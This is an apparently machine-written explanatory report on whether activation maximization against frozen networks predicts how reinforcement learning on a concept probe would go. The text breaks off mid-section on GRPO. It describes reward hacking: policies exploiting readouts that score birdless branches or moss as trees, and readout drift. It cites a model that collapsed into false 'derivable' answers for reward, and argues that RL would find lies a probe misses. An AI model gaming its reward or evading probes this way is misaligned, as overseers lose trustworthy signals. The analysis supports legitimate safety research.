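# Input maximization against frozen networks as evidence about reinforcement learning on concept readouts

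## The inference from optimized inputs to trained policies

Activation maximization searches for an input that makes a chosen unit or score inside a neural network as high as possible, without changing the network. When researchers run this search on an image network's "tree" unit, the resulting image often does not look like a tree. In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more frequent. Developers can also take that reward from the same sort of unit or score inside a network.

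Some writers on AI risk infer from input maximization that an AI trained by reinforcement learning to excite a network's representation of a concept would end up as far from the concept as the strange image is from a tree. If they are right, this is bad news for a promising kind of training, since rewards read from a network's internals could teach things, such as factual accuracy, that outside graders can check only with great effort.

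### The terms, with one example

Suppose a language model writes short descriptions of places, and its developers want trees in them.

The language model is a neural network, a calculation that turns an input into an output. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Sentences about an oak wood and a car park produce different activations with the same weights.

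A concept here is a property that a text or image can have, such as containing a tree. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as hidden variables behind the process that generated the training data. A network trained to predict such data will tend to express those variables in its activations, because they help it predict the data.

A readout is a number computed from the activations and taken to show how strongly the concept is present. It can be the activation of one unit, but more often it is the output of a probe, a small classifier fitted to labelled examples. For the tree probe, the developers would collect descriptions with and without trees, run them through the network, and record the list of activations h for each. They would then choose weights w and a constant b so that the score s = w·h + b is high for descriptions with trees and low for the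 others. Fitting can use any feature that separates the two groups, so if every description with trees also mentioned greenery, the probe could detect greenery instead of trees.

The reader is the network whose activations feed the readout. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible description given a prompt. The reward is the number each sampled description receives, here s. A fixed reader's weights stay the same while the policy trains, whereas a moving reader's weights change along with the policy's, usually because the reader is the policy or a recent copy of it.

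The last quantity is KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and its unit is the nat. Suppose the starting model mentions a tree in 10% of its descriptions, and training raises this to 50% without changing how the model writes descriptions with or without trees. The divergence is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. If training raises the share to 100%, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model.

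Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, built a system of this kind to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, to retract or correct its own false claims. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded sample retractions and corrections, and the researchers fitted probes to predict those grades at roughly a ninetieth of the cost. The probes ran on the activations of the original Gemma model, so the scoring system stayed fixed while the policy trained. To compute the reward, the researchers multiplied the probe score by a judge model's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic, since a probe fitted to one property need not detect the others.

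### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the inference runs as follows.

1. An input that maximizes a concept's activation in a network often lacks the concept.
2. Reinforcement learning on a readout of the concept also maximizes that activation.
3. So a policy trained in this way will leave the concept behind.

The first premise has to be tested by experiment. The second depends heavily on what "maximizes" means. Activation maximization searches for the single input x with the highest score s(x). Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy π to raise the average of s(y) over the outputs y that π produces, often minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. An average cannot exceed the maximum, and it equals the maximum only if the policy puts all its probability on top-scoring outputs.

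Premise 2 is therefore true in the limiting case where the policy can produce every input that the search could reach, the penalty is zero, and training runs until no improvement is left. Actual training falls short of this limit, and the question is how far. The tree-writing policy that goes from 10% to 100% has raised its average score a good deal, but the starting model might have written every description it writes.

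### The faciest possible image

People argued publicly over this comparison before there was much evidence about it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Part of that argument is that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component makes the result worthless. Grace responded that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is hardly a face, but machine-learning systems that imitate faces do not leave out the nose.

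Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not persuaded. He granted that AI systems can figure out what a face is, but argued that asking them for the "faciest possible thing" produces something not very human.

One commenter under the post called this request confused. A face generator of the time turned random noise into an image. Setting the noise to zero, its most probable value, produced an ordinary human face, and the commenter posted an example. Searching for the image that maximizes a classifier's face score might well produce something monstrous, but nobody uses face models that way.

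Another commenter replied that an AI pursuing a goal does use its model in that way. Someone who wants a very good essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which would be a single word, or one word repeated. They would look for the essay that scores highest on a measure of quality, so it matters whether the measure is still reliable for that essay. On this view, it is much harder to build a score that stays accurate under a determined search than one that is accurate in typical cases.

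The first side replied that image generators can combine a model of realistic images with a classifier that steers them, which gives good pictures where the classifier alone gives nightmarish ones, and that an AI could plan the same way. The second side accepted that staying near realistic images prevents the nightmarish results, and compared this to a KL penalty, but objected that the method sacrifices quality for typicality. It said that little quality is lost with faces because they are common in image collections. It predicted that if a generator were trained on every sort of image except faces and then steered with a face classifier, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get.

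The contribution closest to reinforcement learning came from the commenter DaemonicSigil, credited in the follow-up post *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*. It drew on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. DaemonicSigil predicted that if the discriminator stops learning and the generator continues, the faces will turn strange. Many reinforcement-learning systems have a similar pair, an actor that produces behaviour and a critic that scores it. Once the human labels stop, the critic stops improving, and the actor can drift toward behaviour that the critic wrongly scores highly. In this report's terms, the actor is a policy training against a fixed reader. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* applies the same concern to an AI that tries many prompts on an image generator and keeps the best picture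 by its own values. If it searches hard enough, values that were good enough on ordinary pictures may fail. These were predictions, as DaemonicSigil acknowledged about the maximally face-like image, which the commenter had not tried to make.

Much of the disagreement came from treating two compatible claims as if they conflicted. Another commenter pointed out that Grace had argued that learned models of faces leave out nothing important, not that face classifiers withstand attack. A network can model faces very well and still give its top score to something that is not a face. One participant expected that an image tuned to excite a particular person's face-detecting circuitry as strongly as possible would look eerie too. If so, a strange top-scoring image is poor evidence that a network lacks the concept of a face, since people have that concept.

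Neither side's account exactly describes reinforcement learning, because the policy starts out sampling typical outputs, as the face generator does, and each update moves it some way toward the high scores that worried Soares.

### Tree, or green thing

An earlier exchange about trees concerned what the chosen unit encodes. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) observed that networks trained only for predictive power often have a simple internal stand-in for "tree", consisting of one neuron, one channel, or one direction in the space of a few neurons' activations. Wentworth argued that this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of only the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. The positions of a tree's molecules make no difference at a distance, so a system that predicts well with limited capacity will drop them. Wentworth gave about a 70%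 chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain an equally simple stand-in for human values, but only about a 10% chance that this would lead to aligned AI in the short term.

A commenter noticed that in the post's illustration with few trees, the grass was also brown, so the network might have learned to detect either trees or green things in general. The same ambiguity could arise with values. If human values correlated with smiles, dopamine, and presses of the reward button during training, a unit that tracked any of these would seem to represent human values until someone optimized it hard.

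Wentworth replied that the pictures came from a generative adversarial network, whose discriminator would have penalized a generator that treated trees as just greenness. The commenter agreed that the network had to contain the concept somewhere, but doubted that the single node the researchers had picked represented it. Wentworth conceded that this was plausible.

That last concession matters for the inference because it separates the network from the readout. A network might have one activation for trunks and branches and another for greenness, with a readout that adds the two. An ordinary description of a tree might score 2 + 1 = 3, while a paragraph full of moss, limes and emerald paint might score 0 + 5 = 5. A search for the highest score would then select the second paragraph, even though the network has a good activation for trunks and branches. A better readout of the same network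 would have ranked the tree first, so we can't tell from the odd result alone whether the network or the readout is at fault.

### What "leaving the concept behind" can mean

The conclusion of the inference covers several different failures, and they call for different evidence.

An output exploit is an output that scores high on the readout without having the concept, such as the paragraph about moss and paint. The reader works just as it did before training, but the policy has found a text on which the readout was already wrong before training. To catch this, developers need a verifier, an independent check of whether the concept is there, such as a person who reads the description and looks for a tree.

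Readout drift is a change in the reader's activations that makes the readout track the concept less well, even on the same text. Suppose the policy is its own reader, and a plain sentence about sand dunes scored 0 before training. After the weights are updated, the same sentence could score 4. A check on the policy's new outputs could miss this, so developers would have to run the same labelled texts through the reader before and after training and compare the scores.

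The policy may also come to pursue something other than the concept. It might write about real trees throughout training and pass every verifier while learning to do whatever raises the score. The difference would show only in situations where something other than writing about trees scores higher. Wentworth described a version of this danger for learning from human feedback. If the data are good enough, a learner can predict the feedback better by modelling the process that produces it than by using its existing model of human values, which is the hoped-for outcome.

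A policy's outputs can stop reflecting a concept that its activations still represent. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports an example in which a three-billion-parameter language model was trained on logic puzzles to say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model received some reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, but was rewarded for "underivable" only if it supplied a certificate that a checker accepted. When answering "derivable" without a proof had the higher expected reward, the model could collapse into giving that answer on most puzzles where it was false. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, a linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still recover the truth from the collapsed model's activations. However, the reward came from the checker and did not involve the probe, so training had no direct incentive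 to distort the readout. The result therefore doesn't show whether a probe would remain as reliable if its output were rewarded.

Activation maximization can exhibit only the output exploit. It changes no weights, so the reader cannot drift, and it trains no policy that could come to pursue a different goal. The strange tree image proves that a high-scoring input without the concept exists for that network and readout, but not that a policy would ever produce one. Reinforcement learning with a fixed reader, as in the work of Prasad and colleagues, also keeps drift out of the reward, but the policy can still exploit the readout or acquire some other goal. Drift can also matter after training in that work, because the researchers choose the best of several samples by running their probes on the trained policy's own activations, relying on the weights it shares with the original model.

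## What maximizing an input against a frozen network shows

The inference starts from the premise that an input that maximizes a concept's activation often lacks the concept. Most of the evidence comes from image networks, where researchers have used activation maximization since Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009. How well the premise holds depends on which inputs the search can reach and how the network was trained.

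### Climbing from noise

An image classifier is a network that gives a picture a score for each of many categories. Write θ for its weights, x for the pixel values of a picture, and a(θ, x) for the activation of one chosen unit. The goal is then:

x* = arg maxₓ a(θ, x)

Nobody can try every picture, so researchers climb toward a high activation in small steps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set out the usual procedure. They freeze θ and fill the first picture, x₀, with random noise. They then compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased, and move all the pixels a small distance along it:

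xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(θ, xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size. They repeat this until the activation passes a threshold or they have taken a set number of steps. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but the pictures stay fixed and the weights change.

This kind of climb ends at a local maximum, a picture whose score no small change would raise. The published pictures therefore score very high, but none is guaranteed to be the highest-scoring, or "faciest possible," image.

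Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran the plain procedure on the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories. The final picture strongly activated the unit, and CaffeNet classified it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. Starting from a photograph instead of noise can produce an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

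The gradient partly explains the static. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that it often has large high-frequency components, meaning it pushes neighbouring pixels in different directions, whereas natural photographs mostly vary more smoothly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace some of this to network operations that skip or merge pixels, but say they don't fully understand it. They also found that a long enough search tends to reveal, underneath the noise, some of what the unit detects. So these pictures may contain some of the concept, but a person can hardly find it.

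### Searching among realistic pictures

In this work, a prior is anything that makes the search favour realistic pictures. The simplest is a penalty R(x), so the search maximizes a(x) − R(x) instead of a(x). R can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore large for noisy images and small for smooth ones. The search then keeps a noisy pattern only if it raises the activation more than it raises the penalty.

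Olah and colleagues also randomly shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees, and resized it by up to 5% before each optimization step. These changes favour patterns that excite the unit in many positions over patterns that excite it only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. They also represented the picture as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which leaves the objective unchanged but makes the optimization less likely to add fine noise.

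Zhu and Cangelosi combined the last two methods on four classifiers, three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. The "ladybug" units gave red-and-black spotted patterns, and the "pineapple" units gave clusters of yellow and green. MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to give several ladybugs in one picture. Similarly, maximizing CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit under hand-made priors gives scattered pieces of shiny green skin and no single pepper. CaffeNet may detect only the skin, or a search that changes pixels separately may find it easier to add another patch of skin than to build a whole pepper.

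An experiment with a stronger prior favours the second explanation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched through the inputs of an image generator, a second network G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. They looked for

y* = arg max_y [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where y is the code and λ, set at 0.005, mildly discourages extreme codes. The gradient runs back from the chosen unit through the picture and the generator to the code, and the weights of both networks stay frozen. The same CaffeNet units now produced recognizable candles, bananas and convertibles, many of them single objects with a sensible overall shape. The classifier had not changed at all. Only the set of pictures open to the search had.

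The generator might draw a nice candle whatever the classifier detects. To test this, the researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered categories, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, swapped the colour channels, or blurred the pictures. With the same generator, the units for altered categories produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects, so the pictures reflected what the classifiers had learned. However, the researchers had chosen the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and quality fell for classifiers built less like the one used to train the generator. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was, so they could not tell from the activation alone whether a search had gone wrong.

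Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune fit all these methods into one formula. They treat the search as drawing pictures from a probability distribution p(x)p(c|x), where p(x) is how common a picture is and p(c|x) is the classifier's probability that it belongs to category c. Each step is then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + noise

The ε₁ term moves the search toward the category, and the ε₂ term moves it toward pictures that are common regardless of category. The plain search sets ε₂ to zero, which treats every possible grid of pixels as equally common, and almost all such grids look like static. In the exchange about faces, Soares had in mind a search with ε₂ at or near zero, while the commenters who proposed steering an image generator with a classifier wanted a large ε₂.

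A large ε₂ does not guarantee the concept, though. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used the generator to search for pictures that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The prior had removed the static but did not correct the network's association of branches with birds. This kind of failure is arguably more worrying for reinforcement learning, because a policy could produce a birdless branch while staying within the range of normal pictures.

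Later work still relies on priors. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the search to diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise in stages. Its method starts from a picture already steered toward the chosen feature and adds several regularizers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-made priors introduce their own biases. It instead looks for a distribution of pictures that excites the unit while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural pictures, as measured by KL divergence.

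### Changing the network instead of the search

The static also disappears if developers train the classifier differently. In adversarial training they choose weights by solving

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, c) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where L measures the classification error on a photograph x of category c. For each photograph, the inner step finds the small change δ, no larger than r, that most increases the error. The outer step then adjusts the weights to classify the changed photograph correctly.

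In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier with a standard one. They maximized single activations in the next-to-last layer with no penalty, random shifts or generator. The standard network often produced meaningless images that looked much like the starting image. The adversarially trained network produced easily recognizable features, which also appeared in the real photographs that activated the same units most strongly.

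A related test by Engstrom and colleagues suggests why. They altered one photograph until its activations matched those of a quite different photograph. They could do this with the standard network while barely changing the picture, but the adversarially trained network required changes much larger than those used in its training. Tiny adjustments no longer add up to a big difference in that network's activations, so a search has to produce something visible in the image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports similar benefits in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

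Adversarial training does not necessarily give a network human concepts. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers. For each of the six pairs, the researchers searched a generator's codes and found pictures that the two classifiers confidently put into different categories. They then asked people what the pictures showed. At most one of the two classifications can match a given person's answer, so at least one classifier has an error that neither its training nor the generator's realistic prior removed. In earlier comparisons between robust and ordinary classifiers, people mostly agreed with the robust one.

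### How much a maximum reveals about ordinary inputs

A tree unit may still detect trees well in ordinary images even if a search for the input that maximizes it returns something monstrous. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt any inference from a unit's maximizing input to its everyday behaviour.

The researchers first built networks in which the input that maximizes a unit is unrelated to what the unit detects in photographs. In one, they started with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during maximization, with 99.49% accuracy on new examples. Its output blocks the donut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when it is synthetic, and a final unit passes on whatever remains. The final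 unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but maximizing it produces a donut. The researchers put such circuits behind every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that maximized pictures usually drive activations well above anything a photograph produces. The researchers added units that stay at zero until activations rise that high. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then yielded nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a network's owner can also change the maximized pictures by further training, without altering the architecture.

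These deceptions are deliberate, and they prove only that a network can behave one way on photographs and another under a search. Geirhos and colleagues then looked for the same difference in an ordinary Inception-V1. They used the methods of Olah and colleagues to make pictures that maximize units in the last layer, and compared the pictures' activations in every layer with those of real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The maximized pictures scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third. High activation at the end of a network can thus come from unusual activity in earlier layers, and a probe attached to a middle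 layer could receive activations quite unlike those it was fitted on.

The third part of the work is a theorem about predicting a function f from its extremes. Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs give f its lowest and highest values, and what those values are. If they guess the midpoint of those values for any other input, they will be wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error if f may be any function, any neural network, or any network trained in the standard way to fit data. This holds even if f is known never to decrease.

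For example, suppose the input is one number between 0 and 1, and two units both have activation 0 at x = 0 and activation 1 at x = 1. The first stays close to 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises sharply, while the second rises sharply at once and stays close to 1 from x = 0.01 onward. At x = 0.5 their activations are about 0 and about 1, so any guess based only on the end points must be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. For most of the same kinds of function, the end points don't even determine whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Exact prediction requires very strong assumptions, for example that f is a straight line in a single variable.

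The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and real networks are not the worst case. Maximized pictures can still suggest what a unit detects, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not for confirmation. For reinforcement learning, the theorem means that neither a monstrous picture nor a beautiful one settles whether the readout works on the fairly ordinary outputs that a policy produces early in training.

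### Maximizing features with text

Input maximization against language models is closer to the case of the tree-writing policy. Their inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed slightly in the direction of a gradient. A method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient instead uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score, tries a sample of them, keeps the best, and repeats.

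Left to itself, this search usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty for unnatural text:

maximize f(t) − λ H(t)

Here f(t) is the activation for the prompt t, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a language model assigns to its tokens. Predictable text has a low H. The researchers kept a population of prompts with different values of λ, which gave them a range of trade-offs between activation and fluency.

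One experiment searched for 12-token prompts that the model Pythia-12B would continue with "dog". Each prompt's score was the logit of "dog" minus the logit of the most likely alternative. Logits are the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. The search excluded prompts containing "dog", because otherwise it often just repeated the word.

| Prompt | Cross-entropy (nats per token) | Logit difference |
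|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 4.3 | −1.58 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 5.3 | 3.24 |
| "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" | 5.8 | 3.59 |
| A garbled string beginning "canine reading" | 9.8 | 4.62 |

Excerpts of this length from the Pile, a large collection of texts, average 3.7 nats per token with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues count anything below about 6 as within the normal range. By that standard, most of the gain came from text that is odd but not outlandish. The last 1.03 units of score required another 4 nats per token, or about 48 nats over 12 tokens, which makes the final prompt about 10²¹ times less probable under the model than the one above it.

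Some of the strangest prompts still contained the concept. One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example". An intelligible prompt ending in "so for example" gave it an activation of 7.3, and the highest activation found, 10.2, came from a garbled string that still ended with the word "example". For a neuron in an earlier layer, even the prompts with the highest activations had no clear theme.

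Thompson and colleagues also compared their search with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, using 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the search found higher scores than the scan. When they kept the cross-entropy of its prompts below 6 nats, the scan did slightly better. For these directions, the search's advantage came almost entirely from unnatural text.

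*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems at first to contradict this. It tested 205 features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many components, with only a few active at once, so that each ideally stands for one thing. The method of Thompson and colleagues activated 95% of these features more strongly than the best examples from a text collection did. But *ContextBench* accepted prompts with a cross-entropy of up to 9 nats, a much looser limit, and its features were not random directions. The two results are compatible if much of the extra activation lies between 6 and 9 nats, although they come from different language models.

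Some of the searches corrected a feature's label instead of exploiting errors in it. One feature had a misleading automatic description, and the search showed that the feature mostly responds to the number "1". Other searches went wrong in the way the inference predicts. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the task was to rewrite one sentence so that economists would be more likely to call the plan "rash". The search produced text about shingles, fever and headaches, which raised the score for "rash" in the sense of a skin condition instead of recklessness.

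The clearest contrast with pictures comes from *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which searched for prompts that maximize sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Three raters compared prompts for 60 features with each feature's explanation and top examples from real text, and judged on a five-point scale how clearly each prompt showed the feature's pattern. When the search had no fluency penalty, prompts with higher activation were rated clearer (correlation 0.645), and the great majority of prompts that activated a feature more than its best real example were understandable. Adding a fluency penalty did not make the prompts clearer, and in a separate test stronger penalties lowered the activation.

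Two differences from the image experiments probably explain much of this. A token carries meaning by itself, so a text search can't combine thousands of invisible changes as a pixel search can. Many of these features also respond to something narrow, sometimes a single word, which a successful search more or less has to include. The raters checked prompts against what the feature is known to respond to, but a developer wants to know whether a readout matches a concept chosen beforehand. The raters could accept the shingles sentence for a feature that responds to the word "rash", even if that feature doesn't match the developer's concept.

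Even when optimized text has its intended effect, a model processes it differently from natural text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for prompts that make a model continue in the same way as a given natural prompt. The prompts they found relied on tokens that are rare in the training data, and simple classifiers using only a few of the model's activations could distinguish them from natural prompts with high accuracy. This resembles what Geirhos and colleagues found for pictures, and it suggests that developers could often detect such text from the model's activations. It also means that a probe fitted to natural text would be scoring activations unlike those it was fitted on.

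### From inputs to policies

The evidence supports a modest form of the first premise. High-scoring inputs without the concept exist for ordinary image classifiers, for a captioning network even among realistic pictures, and for at least some scores computed from text. Whether a search finds one depends heavily on the prior. CaffeNet's candle and bell pepper results show that searches against the same frozen weights can produce inputs with or without the concept.

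Each search could change its input directly, though, and most followed the gradient of the score to do so. A policy is rewarded only for text it writes, and its starting model would almost never write the most extreme prompts found for "dog". The birdless branch and the shingles are harder to dismiss for these reasons, because a policy could express the same wrong idea in ordinary words. How likely it is to do so depends on how training on the score changes its weights.

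## How a readout's score changes a policy's weights

Training can raise a policy's average score on a readout in two ways. The new weights can make high-scoring outputs more likely, or they can change the reader's activations so that the same outputs score higher.

### The gradient of the average score

Write π_θ(y) for the probability that a policy with weights θ produces output y for some prompt. With a fixed reader, a given text always has the same score s(y), and the average score is

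J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) s(y)

Only the probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ_y s(y) ∇π_θ(y) = E[ s(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ]

This is the score-function gradient. (Here "score" is the statistical term for ∇log π and is unrelated to the readout's score s.) To estimate it, a training program samples some outputs, computes the weight change that would make each one more likely, and multiplies that change by the output's score. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that this requires only the score's values, not its derivatives. The method therefore works for discrete outputs such as text, although its estimates tend to be noisier than those of methods that use derivatives.

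With a moving reader, the score of a given text also depends on the weights. The product rule then adds a second term:

∇J = E[ s(y, θ) ∇log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇_θ s(y, θ) ]

The added term is the pathwise gradient, which is the change in the policy's weights that would raise the texts' scores with the texts held fixed. For a linear probe with weights w that reads activations h, the three procedures compare as follows.

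| Procedure | Gradient for one input or output | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization | (∂h/∂x)ᵀ w | The input x |
| Score-function gradient | s(y) ∇log π_θ(y) | The probability of output y |
| Pathwise gradient, moving reader | (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ w | The activations for a given text |

Activation maximization and the pathwise gradient both propagate the probe's weights w backward through the network, so both contain information about which small changes would raise the score. The score-function gradient depends on w only through the single number s. The pathwise gradient is therefore more similar to activation maximization, but standard reinforcement learning omits it.

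The usual derivation omits the pathwise term because, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *REAL*, it assumes that the reward does not depend on the policy's weights. They had to restore the term because they were training language models to grade text and computed each predicted grade from the model's own probabilities for the digits. Their reward measured how close that prediction came to a known correct grade, so the pathwise term pulled the prediction toward that grade. When the reward is simply a readout's score, there is no correct answer to aim for, and the term only pushes the score up.

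Whether a program computes the score-function term or the pathwise term can depend on whether a developer puts a quantity in the reward or the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the KL penalty. If developers add an estimate of the divergence to the reward, the software treats it as a constant and computes only the score-function term. If they add it to the loss, which the software differentiates, they get only the pathwise term. For the simplest estimate, log(π/π_ref), the pathwise term averages to zero, so a penalty placed in the loss does not restrain the policy on average. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies several open-source projects with code that differentiates through the estimate. Moving a probe's score from the reward to the loss also replaces the score-function term with the pathwise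 term, but the probe's pathwise term generally doesn't average to zero.

### Two descriptions and a scale

Suppose the tree-writing policy chooses between two descriptions. One is about moss and green paint, contains no tree, and has a readout score of 0.9. The other is about an oak and scores 0.6. The network multiplies both scores by a trainable scale c, which starts at 1. The policy picks the moss with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is another weight that starts at 0, so p = 0.5. The average score is

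J = c [0.9p + 0.6(1 − p)] = 0.75

The score-function gradient acts on the choice:

∂J/∂a = c p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075

The pathwise gradient acts on the scale:

∂J/∂c = 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.75

With a step size of 0.1, the change to a raises the probability of the moss from 0.5 to about 0.502 and the average score from 0.75 to about 0.7506. The change to c raises the scale to 1.075 and the average score to about 0.806 without changing what the policy writes. The change to a is what this report earlier called an output exploit, and the change to c is readout drift.

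If the oak scored 0.9 and the moss 0.6, the score-function gradient would favour the oak, but the gradient on the scale would still be 0.75. So a scalar reward at least depends on the readout ranking the outputs correctly, whereas the scale can rise even when the ranking is wrong.

The tenfold gap between 0.075 and 0.75 comes from an arbitrary detail of the example's setup. If the network stored the scale as c = u/100, with u starting at 100, it would behave the same, but the gradient on u would be 0.0075, ten times smaller than the gradient on the choice. How far each change can raise the average doesn't depend on the units. Changing the choice can't raise it above 0.9 while c stays at 1, but changing c can raise it without limit, or up to 1 if the probe converts its result into a probability.

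### Reward reinforces what the policy samples

A program can't sum over every possible description, so it samples a few hundred or thousand outputs per update. An output it never samples earns no reward, however highly it would score. The garbled prompt that did best in the search for "dog" had a cross-entropy of 9.8 nats per token over 12 tokens, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁵¹ under the model. A search that edits tokens can build that prompt, but a policy that starts from the model will practically never sample it by chance.

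Training can still make unsampled outputs more likely, because probabilities add up to one and making a low-scoring output rarer raises the probability of others. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on low-reward samples promotes sequences of words that have not appeared before, while training on high-reward samples strengthens sequences that have. But the released probability goes to unsampled outputs regardless of their scores, so it doesn't lead the policy to an exploit as a derivative of the readout would.

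In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested how rare an output can be before reinforcement learning misses it, using three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. After some training, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly by itself, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then gave all three the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. Two models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, went from succeeding on 0% of attempts to 48%.

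Gemma's occasional early successes, recorded in the logs, explain the difference. Before the reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts may have been enough to start with. When Qu showed the other two models 100 worked examples of combined problems, they began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then helped them too. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, went from 6% to 45%.

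These were correct solutions, but the update uses only the reward, so it would treat an exploit with the same reward in the same way. This supports an argument in a forum post, *No, detached linear probes won't save us*. ("Detached" means that the software treats the probe's score as a constant.) The post supposes an extremely good probe that misses only one lie in every 10,000 sampled outputs. It argues that reinforcement learning would find such lies anyway, since it already teaches models to do things that the starting model would not manage in 10,000 tries. With 500 samples per update, an output that rare appears about once every 20 updates, and it becomes more likely each time it earns a high reward. The limit still holds if the exploits are so rare that training never samples one, as the two models that learned nothing show.

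### Comparing outputs within a group

Many programs do not use the raw score. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the program samples several outputs for the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

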